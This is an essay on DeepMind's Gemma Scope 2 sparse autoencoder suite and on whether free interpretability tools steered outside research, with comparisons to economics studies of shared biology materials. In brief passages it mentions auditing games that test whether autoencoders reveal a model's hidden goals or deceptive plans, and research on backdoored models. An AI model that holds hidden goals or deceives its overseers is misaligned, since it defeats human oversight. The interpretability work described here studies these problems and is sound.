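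Having several suites lets researchers check whether a problem affects more than one design or model family. A few extremely large activations, for example, can dominate the usual measure of error and hide how well an SAE reconstructs everything else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) measured reconstruction in 44 SAEs from both Gemma Scope releases, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 set, and separately in six from Qwen-Scope. For one Gemma Scope SAE, correcting for these activations raised the share of variance left unexplained only from 22.6% to 23.8%. Qwen-Scope was harder to compare because the Qwen team had excluded very large activations from training without specifying the cut-off.

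## Gemma Scope 2: a larger release after the decision

DeepMind released a second suite, for its newer Gemma 3 models, on December 19, 2025, nine months after it deprioritized SAE research. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), describes the suite as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained more than 1 trillion parameters in total.

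### What the suite contains

The new suite covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs for the residual stream and both sublayers, and transcoders for the MLP sublayer. The 4B model, which has 34 layers, has 816 SAEs across its two versions, not counting the extra sets.

The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists tools including crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once.

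| Tool | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders | Every layer | About 16,000 and 262,000 | 10 and 100 |
| SAEs, wider choice | Four layers of each model | About 16,000 to 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Transcoders, wider choice | The same four layers | About 16,000 to 262,000 | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Crosscoders | The same four layers, combined | About 65,000 to 1 million | 50 and 150 |
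| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers combined, 270M and 1B models only | About 262,000 and 524,000 | 50 and 150 |

The four layers lie 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The forum post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream SAEs at these layers for finding latents behind a particular behavior, and the transcoders on every layer for tracing circuits. Google's download instructions, *Gemma Scope 2*, suggest a medium L0 and a width of about 65,000 or 262,000 for most purposes.

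Neuronpedia again hosted the demo and the dashboards. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, counted more than 64 million latents that visitors could browse. In late January, almost six weeks after the release, they were still uploading dashboards and labels for some of the models.

### Latents that fire too often

The sparsity penalty in the first suite limited how many latents fired on an average token, but not how the firing was spread among them. If p₁ is the share of tokens on which the first latent fires, and so on, then

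L0 = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

Four latents have a combined L0 of 0.4 whether each fires on 10% of tokens or one fires on 37% and the other three on 1% each. Training can therefore produce a few latents that fire almost constantly, as long as others fire rarely enough to compensate. Lieberum and colleagues had found a cluster of such latents in the first suite, and these latents often seem to have no clear meaning.

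In the March 2025 report, Smith and colleagues tried a penalty that rises faster for latents that fire often. In simplified notation, each latent adds

λ · p · (1 + p / s)

where s is a rate the researcher chooses. When p is far below s, this is almost the same as the old penalty. If λ is 1 and s is 10%, the four even latents now cost 0.8 in total, and the uneven set costs about 1.8. The new penalty removed most of the high-frequency latents from SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, while making reconstruction slightly worse.

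Smith and colleagues weren't sure that this was an improvement. Some of the frequent latents might represent something real that nobody had managed to interpret. The penalty might also split one meaningless latent into several equally meaningless ones that fire less often. When a reader raised the first possibility in the comments, a team member replied that it was quite plausible and that they had shared the penalty as an interesting idea, "not as something we're confident is a superior method". The team member added that they would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing with SAE work.

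Gemma Scope 2 uses an aggressive version of this penalty and a second penalty that keeps L0 close to a chosen target. McDougall and colleagues report that no latents now fire on more than 10% of tokens, and that latents that fire less often get slightly higher interpretability scores. Neither result settles the doubts from March, because a meaningless latent that fires on 12% of tokens could split into two that fire on 6% each and satisfy the limit. The paper's evaluation section has no probing or steering tests, which might show whether the change made the SAEs more useful.

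### Matryoshka training against absorption

The second change is Matryoshka training, the design that had done well on SAEBench. It addresses feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues had found in the first suite. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, score the reconstruction from each nested group of latents separately:

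reconstruction loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the first group of latents, x̂₂ uses the first two groups, and x̂ₙ uses all of them. The first group is the smallest and tends to learn the most general concepts.

The earlier example with a general direction p and a specific direction c shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that the latent for p is in the first group, the latent for c is in the second, and both concepts are present, so the activation is p + c. Without absorption, the first group reconstructs p and misses c, for a squared error of 1. With full absorption, the latent for p is off, so the first group reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty by λ, because one fewer latent is active, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it lowers the loss only if λ is greater than 1. This protection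 is missing when both latents are in the same group, which may be one reason some absorption remains.

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The smallest of its five nested groups had 2,048 latents. They compared it with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size and the same L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
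| Latents needed per first letter, on average | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, the fault appeared as ordinary SAEs grew larger. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for "Lily" had taken over. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent without such gaps, as well as separate ones for "Lily" and "Sue". The main drawback was that training a Matryoshka SAE with five groups took about 50% longer.

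This is strong evidence that the method reduces absorption. Google DeepMind went further when it announced the new suite, saying that Matryoshka training "resolves certain flaws" in the original. The more modest claim in the forum post, that it helps reduce absorption, is closer to the evidence. Bussmann and colleagues had tested a different activation rule on an older model, and the evaluation section of the technical paper includes no measurements of absorption in the new SAEs.

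*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same latents if someone retrains it or changes its sparsity. Users of Gemma Scope 2 can partly check the effect of retraining, because DeepMind included extra copies of some SAEs trained from different random starting points.

### Real replies from chat models

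The test on harmful prompts had suggested that SAEs for chat models should train on the models' own replies. For Gemma Scope 2, the team took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them. It then fine-tuned the base models' SAEs on these conversations.

Fine-tuning makes it easier to compare a chat model with its base model, because each latent in the chat SAE began as the latent with the same number in the base SAE. Smith and colleagues had also found that SAEs fine-tuned this way were slightly more interpretable than the original chat SAEs.

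The team also gave a few SAEs a short final round of training to both reconstruct the activation and preserve the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original. This should help with errors that are small in the activation but have a large effect on the output.

### Following a computation across layers

The remaining additions are for circuit analysis. If a concept persists through ten layers, ten SAEs may each have a latent for it, and a researcher tracing a computation has to work through all of them. A model may also build up a concept gradually over several layers, in which case an SAE on any one layer captures only part of it.

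DeepMind took its main answer to this problem, the cross-layer transcoder, from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, add up the contributions from the latents at every layer so far. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃·f₁ + D₂₃·f₂ + D₃₃·f₃

where f₁ is the list of latent strengths at layer 1 and D₁₃ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer 3. A concept that persists can now have one latent instead of several.

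In one of Anthropic's examples, a small model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate others that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and those promote "DAG". McDougall and colleagues compared cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on a similar prompt in Gemma 3 1B and found, as Anthropic had, that the cross-layer version needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the result.

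The disadvantage of cross-layer transcoders is their size. A model with 26 layers needs 351 decoders, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders, because every layer needs one for itself and one for each later layer. That helps explain why DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. To save time, it initialized them with latents from the finished single-layer tools. Matryoshka training puts the most general latents first, so the team took latents from the front of each list and skipped any that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

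Ordinary transcoders got a smaller improvement, a skip connection, which passes the layer's input directly to the output through a single matrix. The matrix handles the linear part of what the layer does, and the latents represent the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that the skip connection reduced the error for both kinds of transcoder.

A cross-layer transcoder can still misrepresent how a model works. When Anthropic replaced a small model's MLP sublayers with its largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a report on a one-week project, describes how these transcoders can hide intermediate steps. Suppose a model gets from "Paris" to "French" by first working out "France". A cross-layer latent for "Paris" can write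 "French" directly into a later layer, which gives the right output with fewer active latents but leaves out "France". The report demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and has only preliminary evidence from real language models. But the cause is the same sparsity pressure that produces absorption, so such circuits are worth checking by intervening on the model.

### The stated reasons

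McDougall and colleagues say they built the suite "in response to a surge of recent work" that used SAEs to study how models work and to trace circuits. They do not count this work, but there are clear examples. According to Neuronpedia, participants in Anthropic's fellowship program released a free circuit-tracing library that worked on Gemma 2 2B from the start, using transcoders from the first Gemma Scope. EleutherAI and Goodfire built their own versions. The first suite had only one set of transcoders, for its smallest model, so people who wanted to trace circuits in larger Gemma models needed more.

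The forum post acknowledges the team's March decision to deprioritize fundamental research on tools like SAEs, but adds, "we still hope these will serve as a useful tool for the community". The announcement on DeepMind's website doesn't mention the decision. It says DeepMind hopes researchers will use the suite to debug unexpected behavior, audit AI agents and develop defenses against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy. Apart from auditing agents, these aims are close to those of July 2024, when Google DeepMind hoped the first suite would help with hallucinations and jailbreaks in larger models.

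These reasons are compatible with the March decision, which made SAE research a lower priority but did not rule out supplying SAEs. Most of the changes in Gemma Scope 2 use methods that DeepMind or others had already published. The listed author roles also suggest that the project took much less of the team's attention than the storage figures imply. McDougall did most of the work, adapting the training code from the first release. The technical paper has six authors, compared with ten for the first.

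Some of the team also had doubts about the new tools. When Anthropic published its work on cross-layer transcoders in March 2025, Arthur Conmy called it exciting but wrote that SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment in them, even after that day's progress. Another team member liked Anthropic's papers as a way to generate hypotheses, partly because Anthropic had given up on finding a single true set of concepts. Conmy became the second author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper, and McDougall also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*.

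### The two lists of open problems

Both technical papers end with a list of problems that the team hoped other researchers would work on. Nanda wrote the 2024 list, which has 25 problems in six groups. The 2025 list has 22 in five groups. McDougall and colleagues say it reflects what the new suite is good for and how their views on SAEs and interpretability had changed over the previous year. They were interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in practical uses such as debugging strange behavior, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

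| Group | In both lists | Only in 2024 | Only in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding SAEs | Matching latents across layers; feature splitting; what SAEs miss; interference in circuits | How latents relate to one another | None |
| Real-world uses | Jailbreaks; red-teaming models; comparing SAE steering with steering vectors; improving steering vectors | None | Failures such as hallucination and unfaithful reasoning; spurious correlations; auditing games |
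| Testing SAEs critically | Whether claims of interpretability hold up; concepts that are not directions; false combinations of concepts | Whether SAEs find the "true" concepts; measures of interpretability | Tasks that allow comparison with simple baselines |
| Circuit analysis | How models add; finding circuits in larger models; circuits that do not depend on the input | None | None |
| Existing questions | Effects of fine-tuning; written reasoning; learning from examples in a prompt; large-scale structure | Concepts spread across attention heads | None |
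| Improving SAEs | None | Circular concepts; concepts spread across layers; storing SAEs with less precise numbers | None |

Eighteen items appear in both lists, seven appear only in the first and four only in the second. The lists therefore have much more in common than a reader would expect from the second one's introduction. Several of the shared items changed, though. The question about feature splitting is now whether Matryoshka SAEs help, and the one about written reasoning is now what happens inside a model when its stated reasoning is unfaithful. The question about addition moves from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 3 4B and concerns whether the model uses the method Anthropic had found in its own model.

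The clearest change is that the whole group of three problems on improving SAEs is missing from the new list. The team may have dropped one of them, concepts spread across layers, partly because the new suite includes crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which are meant to address it. One question about improving SAEs still appears in both lists, which is whether SAEs merge independent concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single latent, and whether this can be fixed.

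Dropping the question about "true" concepts fits the March report, in which Smith and colleagues doubted that a single true set exists. Answering that question would have meant checking whether SAEs had found the right concepts. Under the new item on baselines, researchers would instead look for tasks on which they can compare SAEs with simpler methods, including ones that don't use the model's internals, and measure how well SAEs do.

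But the demand for baselines goes back to at least 2024, when the heading of the group on real-world tasks included the words "compared to fair baselines", months before the negative results on probing and steering. The 2025 heading leaves those words out. Fair comparison had been a condition for any practical claim about SAEs, but in the 2025 list, finding a task that allows one is a research problem of its own. The auditing games added that year test whether SAEs can reveal a model's hidden goals or deceptive plans, a use that Smith and colleagues had already called potentially promising in March.

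### Early uses

By mid-2026, outside researchers were using several parts of the suite. Chopra used the SAEs to study fine-tuning. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined the latents behind the assistant character and other personas in the 4B chat model, chosen because it was one of the most modern models with official SAEs. The study used DeepMind's recommended settings, a width of about 65,000 and a medium L0, and covered three of the four layers available at those settings. It left out layer 29 because steering there had little effect on the model's output in early tests, probably because only a few layers remained to act on the change.

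*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for circuits that AI agents use to write information to memory, read it back and manage what is stored. The main experiments were on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. To check the finding in another model family, the researchers used the transcoders to repeat the experiments on the 1B and 4B chat versions of Gemma 3, finding the relevant latents from scratch. They chose up to ten latents for each operation using 70% of the prompts, then switched them off on the remaining prompts and compared the effect with that of switching off random latents in the same layers.

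In the 1B model, the difference was 0.27 for managing memory but only 0.06 for writing and 0.05 for reading. In the 4B model, the differences for writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33, and the two operations shared more latents. The circuit for managing memory also became detectable before the other two in Qwen3, so the order held in both families. This supports the original finding, and the researchers didn't need to train any transcoders for Gemma to show it. With only two sizes of Gemma, it is harder to tell whether the larger model develops new circuits for writing and reading or its transcoders represent those circuits more clearly.

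## Whether the releases steered outside research toward DeepMind's bets

DeepMind's free transcoders made Gemma 3 an easy choice of second model for the study of agent memory. If enough people choose a model or method because free tools are available for it, the company that released the tools can influence a whole field without instructing anyone. DeepMind openly hoped for some influence. In July 2024, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they wanted to speed up the community's interpretability work and named directions they hoped it would take, such as applying SAEs to modern models and to written reasoning. McDougall and colleagues presented the second suite as a way to accelerate AI safety research.

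"Steering" could mean that Gemma Scope increased the amount of SAE research, that it influenced which models and questions people studied, or that outside researchers kept working on SAEs after DeepMind's own interest fell. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, Gemma Scope might have moved SAE research from Llama models to Gemma without increasing the total.

### Did Gemma Scope increase SAE research?

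If Gemma Scope steered outside research toward SAEs, researchers published more SAE papers after its release in July 2024 than they would have without it. The increase should be largest among groups that could not afford to train their own SAEs, and for questions that require SAEs on many layers. The number of papers on similar methods with no free suite should have grown more slowly.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful count in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from the University of Luxembourg. They collected 199 records, mostly from the main machine learning and language processing conferences, merged duplicates, and kept the 138 studies within their scope. The table sorts these by main topic and year, with the last column ending at October 12, 2026.

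| Main topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE design | 1 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying latents | 0 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 0 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech, images and other media | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
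| Total | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their totals are "not a publication-growth curve", although they appear to show strong growth after Gemma Scope. They selected studies for a review and did not try to count the whole field. They also dated each study by the version they cite, which is often a conference version that came out long after the work became public. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues from September 2023 therefore counts toward 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4 paper from June 2024 counts toward 2025. As a result, some of the apparent growth after Gemma Scope is work that researchers had finished before its release.

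Direct signs of use are even harder to interpret. On Hugging Face, the website that hosts the SAEs, the main Gemma Scope repository had 162 likes about nine months after the release, and the site's page for the Gemma Scope paper lists eight models that cite it. People can like a repository without using it, and researchers who load the SAEs through the SAELens library may never visit the page. Download totals would overstate use, because a single project can fetch hundreds of files and fetch them again on every new machine.

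Measuring how much researchers used Gemma Scope would require reading the papers that cite it, because a citation total counts every kind of citation equally. Some papers run the SAEs, and others mention them in a sentence of background. *Llama Scope* (2024) cites the Gemma Scope paper as one of several earlier efforts to train SAEs on large models, without needing the SAEs themselves. The total also includes papers that use Gemma Scope to argue against SAEs.

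Even a perfect count could not show what caused the growth without a comparison. Suppose SAE papers tripled in the year after the release. If papers on a similar method with no free suite also tripled, Gemma Scope probably added little. If papers on the other method grew by only 50%, there were twice as many SAE papers as expected (3 / 1.5 = 2). The release might explain the difference, but so might anything else that affected SAEs and not the other method.

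Interest in SAEs would have kept rising for a while without DeepMind, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their large demonstrations before July 2024. Outsiders also would not have waited long for SAEs on a capable open model. *Llama Scope* appeared in October 2024, less than three months after Gemma Scope, although its developers may have moved faster because DeepMind had shown that such a suite was possible.

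Savings in compute don't fully explain the enthusiasm for SAEs either. Gemma Scope spared other groups the compute needed to train them, which Lieberum and colleagues put at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. But linear probes had always taken fewer resources to use than SAEs, and they still did after SAEs became free to download. People who chose SAEs over probes in 2024 must have expected to learn more from them, largely because of Anthropic's results.

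Still, the release almost certainly made some studies possible, including the comparisons of absorption and width across many matching SAEs. It is much less clear how large a share of later SAE papers these studies were.

### Did it influence the choice of models and questions?

If Gemma Scope influenced which models researchers chose, SAE studies should use Gemma more often than other interpretability studies do, and some researchers should give the free SAEs as their reason. The second prediction is easy to confirm. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma for AxBench partly because the SAEs were ready to use, and *Many Are My Names* chose the 4B model partly because it had official SAEs.

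The influence can extend to the choice of layers. Chopra studied layers 7, 13 and 22 of Gemma 3 1B as examples of early, middle and late layers. These lie about 27%, 50% and 85% of the way through the model's 26 layers. They match three of the four depths for which DeepMind provided a wide choice of SAEs. Chopra compared three SAE widths, and the middle one was available only at those four depths. The written descriptions of the latents came from Neuronpedia, so most of the study's materials were free, but DeepMind had in effect already chosen which layers would represent early and late processing.

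Researchers could use models other than Gemma when they needed to. Heap and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Pythia. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their own, but still used Gemma 2 2B as one of their two models. A count of studies would show which case is more typical, and could start with Lamsiyah and colleagues' published register of 138 studies, which has fields for the model and the SAE.

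There is less evidence that DeepMind influenced which questions researchers studied. Its two lists of open problems covered so much of the field that many researchers would have worked on something in them anyway. The fastest-growing topic in the survey was speech, images and other media, which went from one study in 2025 to 11 in 2026, and neither list had an item on it.

The decline in work on SAE design fits the idea of steering better, since DeepMind had urged less work on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and dropped its group of problems on improving SAEs. The share of studies mainly about SAE design fell from 28% in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026. But the number of such studies fell only from 12 to 10, with more than two months of 2026 still to come. New work on speech and images also explains part of the drop in share, and without it the 2026 figure would be 18%.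 A field may also turn from design to applications because the designs have become good enough to use.

### Courses, mentors and influence in the other direction

Newcomers are probably easier to influence than established researchers, because they have no methods of their own yet. When the first suite came out, Lieberum and colleagues published a browser-based introduction to interpretability on Neuronpedia, with Gemma 2 2B as its example. ARENA, an AI safety training course, taught with the 2024 SAEs. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the course would replace them with the new ones. A student who has just spent a week with working code for one model has a good reason to use that model again in a first project, even if another would suit the question better.

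DeepMind could also steer outside research through mentoring. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, also supervises researchers in the training program MATS. Kantamneni and Engels, who led the study of 113 data sets, did that work in his group there. Nanda also co-authored SAEBench and the papers on the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. The team that built Gemma Scope therefore advised much of what looks like outside research on SAEs.

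The probing study was one of the most thorough negative results on SAEs from outside DeepMind, but its lead authors had a mentor who also worked on DeepMind's own experiment. AxBench provides better independent evidence against SAEs, although it also relied on Gemma Scope.

The mentoring does not seem to have biased the findings toward DeepMind's product. Kantamneni and Engels had wanted SAEs to win. Several times they found a promising result, looked for a stronger baseline, and saw the advantage disappear. They then published a negative result about a method their mentor's team had invested in heavily. If Nanda's supervision influenced the work, it probably affected what they chose to test and how strict they were about baselines.

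DeepMind also followed others, for example when it adopted cross-layer transcoders. It cited a surge of outside work as a reason for building the second suite, so outside demand seems to have kept it supplying a tool it otherwise had less reason to build.

However, the first release created some of that demand. Its transcoders had made it easier to trace circuits in Gemma 2 2B, which gave people a reason to want them for larger models too. DeepMind and outside researchers influenced each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the influence came from either side.

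### Did outside work continue after March 2025?

If outside research had depended on DeepMind's enthusiasm, new SAE papers should have become rarer after the March 2025 report. The decline would have taken some time, because people finish projects they have started and conferences take months to review papers. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) still called SAEs promising in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, which came out in November 2025, but they may well have begun the review before DeepMind's announcement.

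By late 2026, this delay could no longer plausibly explain why outside researchers were still working on SAEs after DeepMind had turned to other work. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite at least five SAE papers that first appeared in August or September 2026, on subjects including hidden backdoors in models, refusal of harmful requests and the wording of search queries. Alibaba had also released its own SAE suites.

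Some researchers were still trying to build better SAEs, research that DeepMind had deprioritized. In October 2026, *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues) introduced a design called BeFOND. An ordinary SAE scores all its latents in one step, so two latents with similar directions can both get high scores when only one is needed, as with the third latent in the worked example at the start. BeFOND has no encoder. It instead adjusts the latents repeatedly, and as one latent accounts for more of the activation, the scores of overlapping latents fall.

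Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with Gemma Scope's SAEs as one of the baselines. With 524,000 latents, BeFOND matched the SAEs on sparse probing after about 6 million training tokens, compared with DeepMind's 8 billion, and it kept improving as they made it wider. BeFOND probably reduces computation by less than it reduces training tokens, because its repeated adjustment takes more computation for each activation.

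Gemma 2 2B was more than two years old by then, but it was still convenient for testing new SAE designs because Gemma Scope and SAEBench both provide results to compare against. A free release can therefore keep shaping research long after its sponsor has moved on. This may be good for a field, because comparisons on a familiar model are easier to check. But researchers could also end up with designs that decompose Gemma 2 2B very well and are less useful for newer models, which reason at length before they answer.

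DeepMind's change of direction was also a weak test of whether outside researchers depended on it, because the team kept supplying SAEs and outsiders never had to work without its support. A much clearer test would be a company withdrawing its files and closing its demo.

### What the later studies found

Studies disagree about whether continued work on SAEs has been useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues concluded that much of this disagreement comes from differences in the task, the baseline and the information each method receives.

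One study removed information about language from text embeddings so that a search could match documents across languages, while another strengthened that information to make a model answer in a chosen language. Whether the same latents help or hurt would therefore depend on the task. Prompt wording can matter just as much. In a study of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, F1 improved by about 37 points with one prompt template and only 3 with another.

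CLaS-Bench, the second of the language studies, also compared SAEs with a simple baseline on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while steering with the same kind of difference among SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. The result is still useful because most of the earlier negative findings came from a different model.

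The survey advises researchers who already know what they want to detect to start with a well-tuned probe, and those who want to control a model's output to try a simple direction before using an SAE. It considers an SAE more attractive when researchers can reuse its latents for many questions or are looking for something unexpected. This is very close to DeepMind's advice of December 2025. The agreement may reflect DeepMind's influence, but the survey reached its view by comparing published results, and those results could have led to the same view without DeepMind's help.

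### What cheaper access did in biology

Economists have studied the effect of shared research tools in biology, where they could compare similar materials with and without easy access. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) examined biological resource centers, which store cell lines, microorganisms and DNA and supply them to other laboratories. Important discoveries are more likely to end up in a good collection, and scientists would have cited them often anyway, so Furman and Stern had to separate the effect of the collection from the quality of its contents.

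The study looked at materials that moved from less accessible collections into the American Type Culture Collection, the largest center of its kind. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the study compared 108 articles whose materials were transferred with 108 similar articles whose materials had not become easier to get. Citations rose by 57% to 135% after the transfers. The gain was 70% for articles from leading journals and 116% for articles from lesser-known ones. Stern suggested that access to the materials also made later research more diverse.

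A study of laboratory mice measured diversity more directly. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics needed costly licenses to use them and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

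In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used the agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who create a new kind of mouse publish an article describing it, and later users normally cite that article. The sample contained 2,171 such articles, of which the agreements affected 130. Nearly all the others described knock-out mice, which scientists make with a different technique whose patent holder did not enforce its rights.

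The estimate compares the change in citations for the affected mice with the change for the rest. In simplified form:

effect = (affected mice after / affected mice before) / (other mice after / other mice before)

Suppose that an affected article goes from 10 citations a year to 10.4, while a similar article on a knock-out mouse falls from 20 to 16 as it ages. The effect is 1.04 / 0.8 = 1.3, or an increase of 30%, even though the first article's citations barely changed. The real calculation also adjusts for the calendar year, the article's age and lasting differences between articles. Murray and colleagues found these changes:

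| Type of citation | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| From senior scientists new to the mouse | +38% |
| From senior scientists who had cited it before | +13%, not statistically significant |
| Keywords new to research on the mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already used in research on the mouse | Slight fall, not statistically significant |
| From journals new to the mouse | +38% |
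| From journals that had cited it before | +20% |

The additional papers brought more new keywords but not more old ones, so the extra work seems to have gone in new directions. More papers on much the same topics would usually have brought more of both. Citations also increased more four or more years after the agreements took effect (43%) than in the first three years (22%). In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) again found more newcomers and more varied research, and no sign that scientists created fewer new mice.

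The effects differed between the two techniques. Scientists had found it hard to obtain Cre-lox mice, and after the agreement, citations rose by 120% in basic research journals but did not change in applied ones. Onco mice had already been available, but scientists faced restrictions on what they could do with their results. Citations for these mice rose by 57% in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones. Gemma Scope resembles the Cre-lox case more closely, because most outsiders had no comparable SAEs before it.

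### Where the comparison breaks down

These studies make it plausible that Gemma Scope attracted newcomers and led to new kinds of research. But Murray and colleagues could compare how people used the mice before and after the agreements, whereas Gemma Scope has almost no earlier period to compare with, because its SAEs did not exist before July 2024 and Gemma 2 was then only about a month old.

The timing also differs. Mouse researchers did not expect the agreements, and Murray and colleagues found no significant rise in citations just before them, though their year-by-year estimates were imprecise. DeepMind released Gemma Scope when interest in SAEs was already rising. Furman and Stern had to solve this selection problem, and nobody has solved it for Gemma Scope.

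The mouse study also measures diversity within the research on each mouse, so it cannot show whether scientists gave up other promising work to use that mouse. If every additional paper had come from a laboratory that would otherwise have used a knock-out mouse, the total amount of mouse research would not have grown. The estimate would still barely change, because a 30% rise in citations to the few affected articles equals only about 1% of the citations to knock-out mice. This is the more important issue for interpretability, because the worry about Gemma Scope is that it drew people away from better methods.

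Another difference is that DeepMind provided its tool together with a list of problems, a course and mentors, and had its own views on which research mattered, whereas DuPont did not tell mouse researchers which diseases to study. Easier access to SAEs may leave researchers free to explore, as easier access to mice does, but the company offering the SAEs also has some say in what they do next.

### When shared tools cause crowding

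The main benefit of a shared suite is that its builders train the SAEs once and everyone else can start from there. Researchers can also check each other's work on the same latents, as they did after AxBench. Freely available SAEs made it easy to look for faults, so the release probably helped the field correct its overenthusiasm.

It is usually sensible for a researcher to choose a method because someone else has already paid for the tools, since using them costs little. The choice becomes wasteful when too many people make it. Suppose ten groups work on SAEs and produce results worth 100 in total, or 10 each. An eleventh group would raise the total to 104, and its share would be about 9.5, which is more than the 7 it could get from a neglected method. But joining would add only 4 to what the field knows, while the neglected method would add 7. DeepMind did not cause this problem, but a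 free suite makes it worse by making the popular topic easier to enter.

Studies that use the same tool are also affected by the same faults. If absorption leaves gaps in a latent, every study that relies on it will miss the same cases, and agreement between the studies will look like confirmation. Having several suites from different companies reduces this risk but does little about crowding, since a researcher who switches from Gemma Scope to Qwen-Scope is still working on SAEs.

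The number of SAE papers is a poor guide to whether the release was a good thing. A paper that exposes a fault in a popular method may be worth more than one on a neglected alternative, but yet another demonstration of steering without a baseline is worth very little. If Smith and colleagues were right that the field had overinvested in SAEs, Gemma Scope probably contributed to the overinvestment and also helped researchers discover it.

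### A study that could measure the effect

The effect of Gemma Scope 2 on outside research would be easier to study than that of the first suite. Most of the Gemma 3 models came out in March 2025, nine months before their SAEs, so researchers could count the papers on those models before and after the SAEs came out. Alibaba's Qwen3 models would make a reasonable though imperfect comparison. They appeared at about the same time as Gemma 3 and received their official SAEs only in 2026, but other groups had trained some transcoders for them before then.

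Someone would calculate, for each family, the share of interpretability papers on its models that used SAEs or transcoders. Suppose the share is 10% for both families before December 2025, and six months later it is 30% for Gemma 3 and 18% for Qwen3. The share has risen by 20 points for Gemma 3 and 8 for Qwen3, so the release would account for about 12 points of Gemma 3's rise. Dating each paper from the day it first became public would avoid the delay that distorts the survey's totals.

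Researchers would then have to find out who wrote the extra papers. If the writers were new to interpretability, the release probably enlarged the field. If they had previously trained probes on Llama, the release probably drew them away from that work. Repeating the analysis without papers that had a co-author or mentor from DeepMind would show how much of the effect came from the free files and how much from personal ties.

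The coders could test whether DeepMind influenced which questions outside researchers studied by matching each paper to DeepMind's problem lists without knowing the paper's date. They would need a second list for comparison, such as the problems in Sharkey and colleagues' review that DeepMind had left out. If work on DeepMind's problems grew faster than work on the others only after DeepMind published its lists, that would be fairly good evidence of steering.

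Spillovers could bias a comparison between Gemma and other open models in either direction. A good SAE study on Gemma may inspire someone to try the same on Qwen, which would make the releases' effect look too small, while a researcher who abandons Qwen for Gemma would make it look too large. The results would also be imprecise because there are only a few families of open models.

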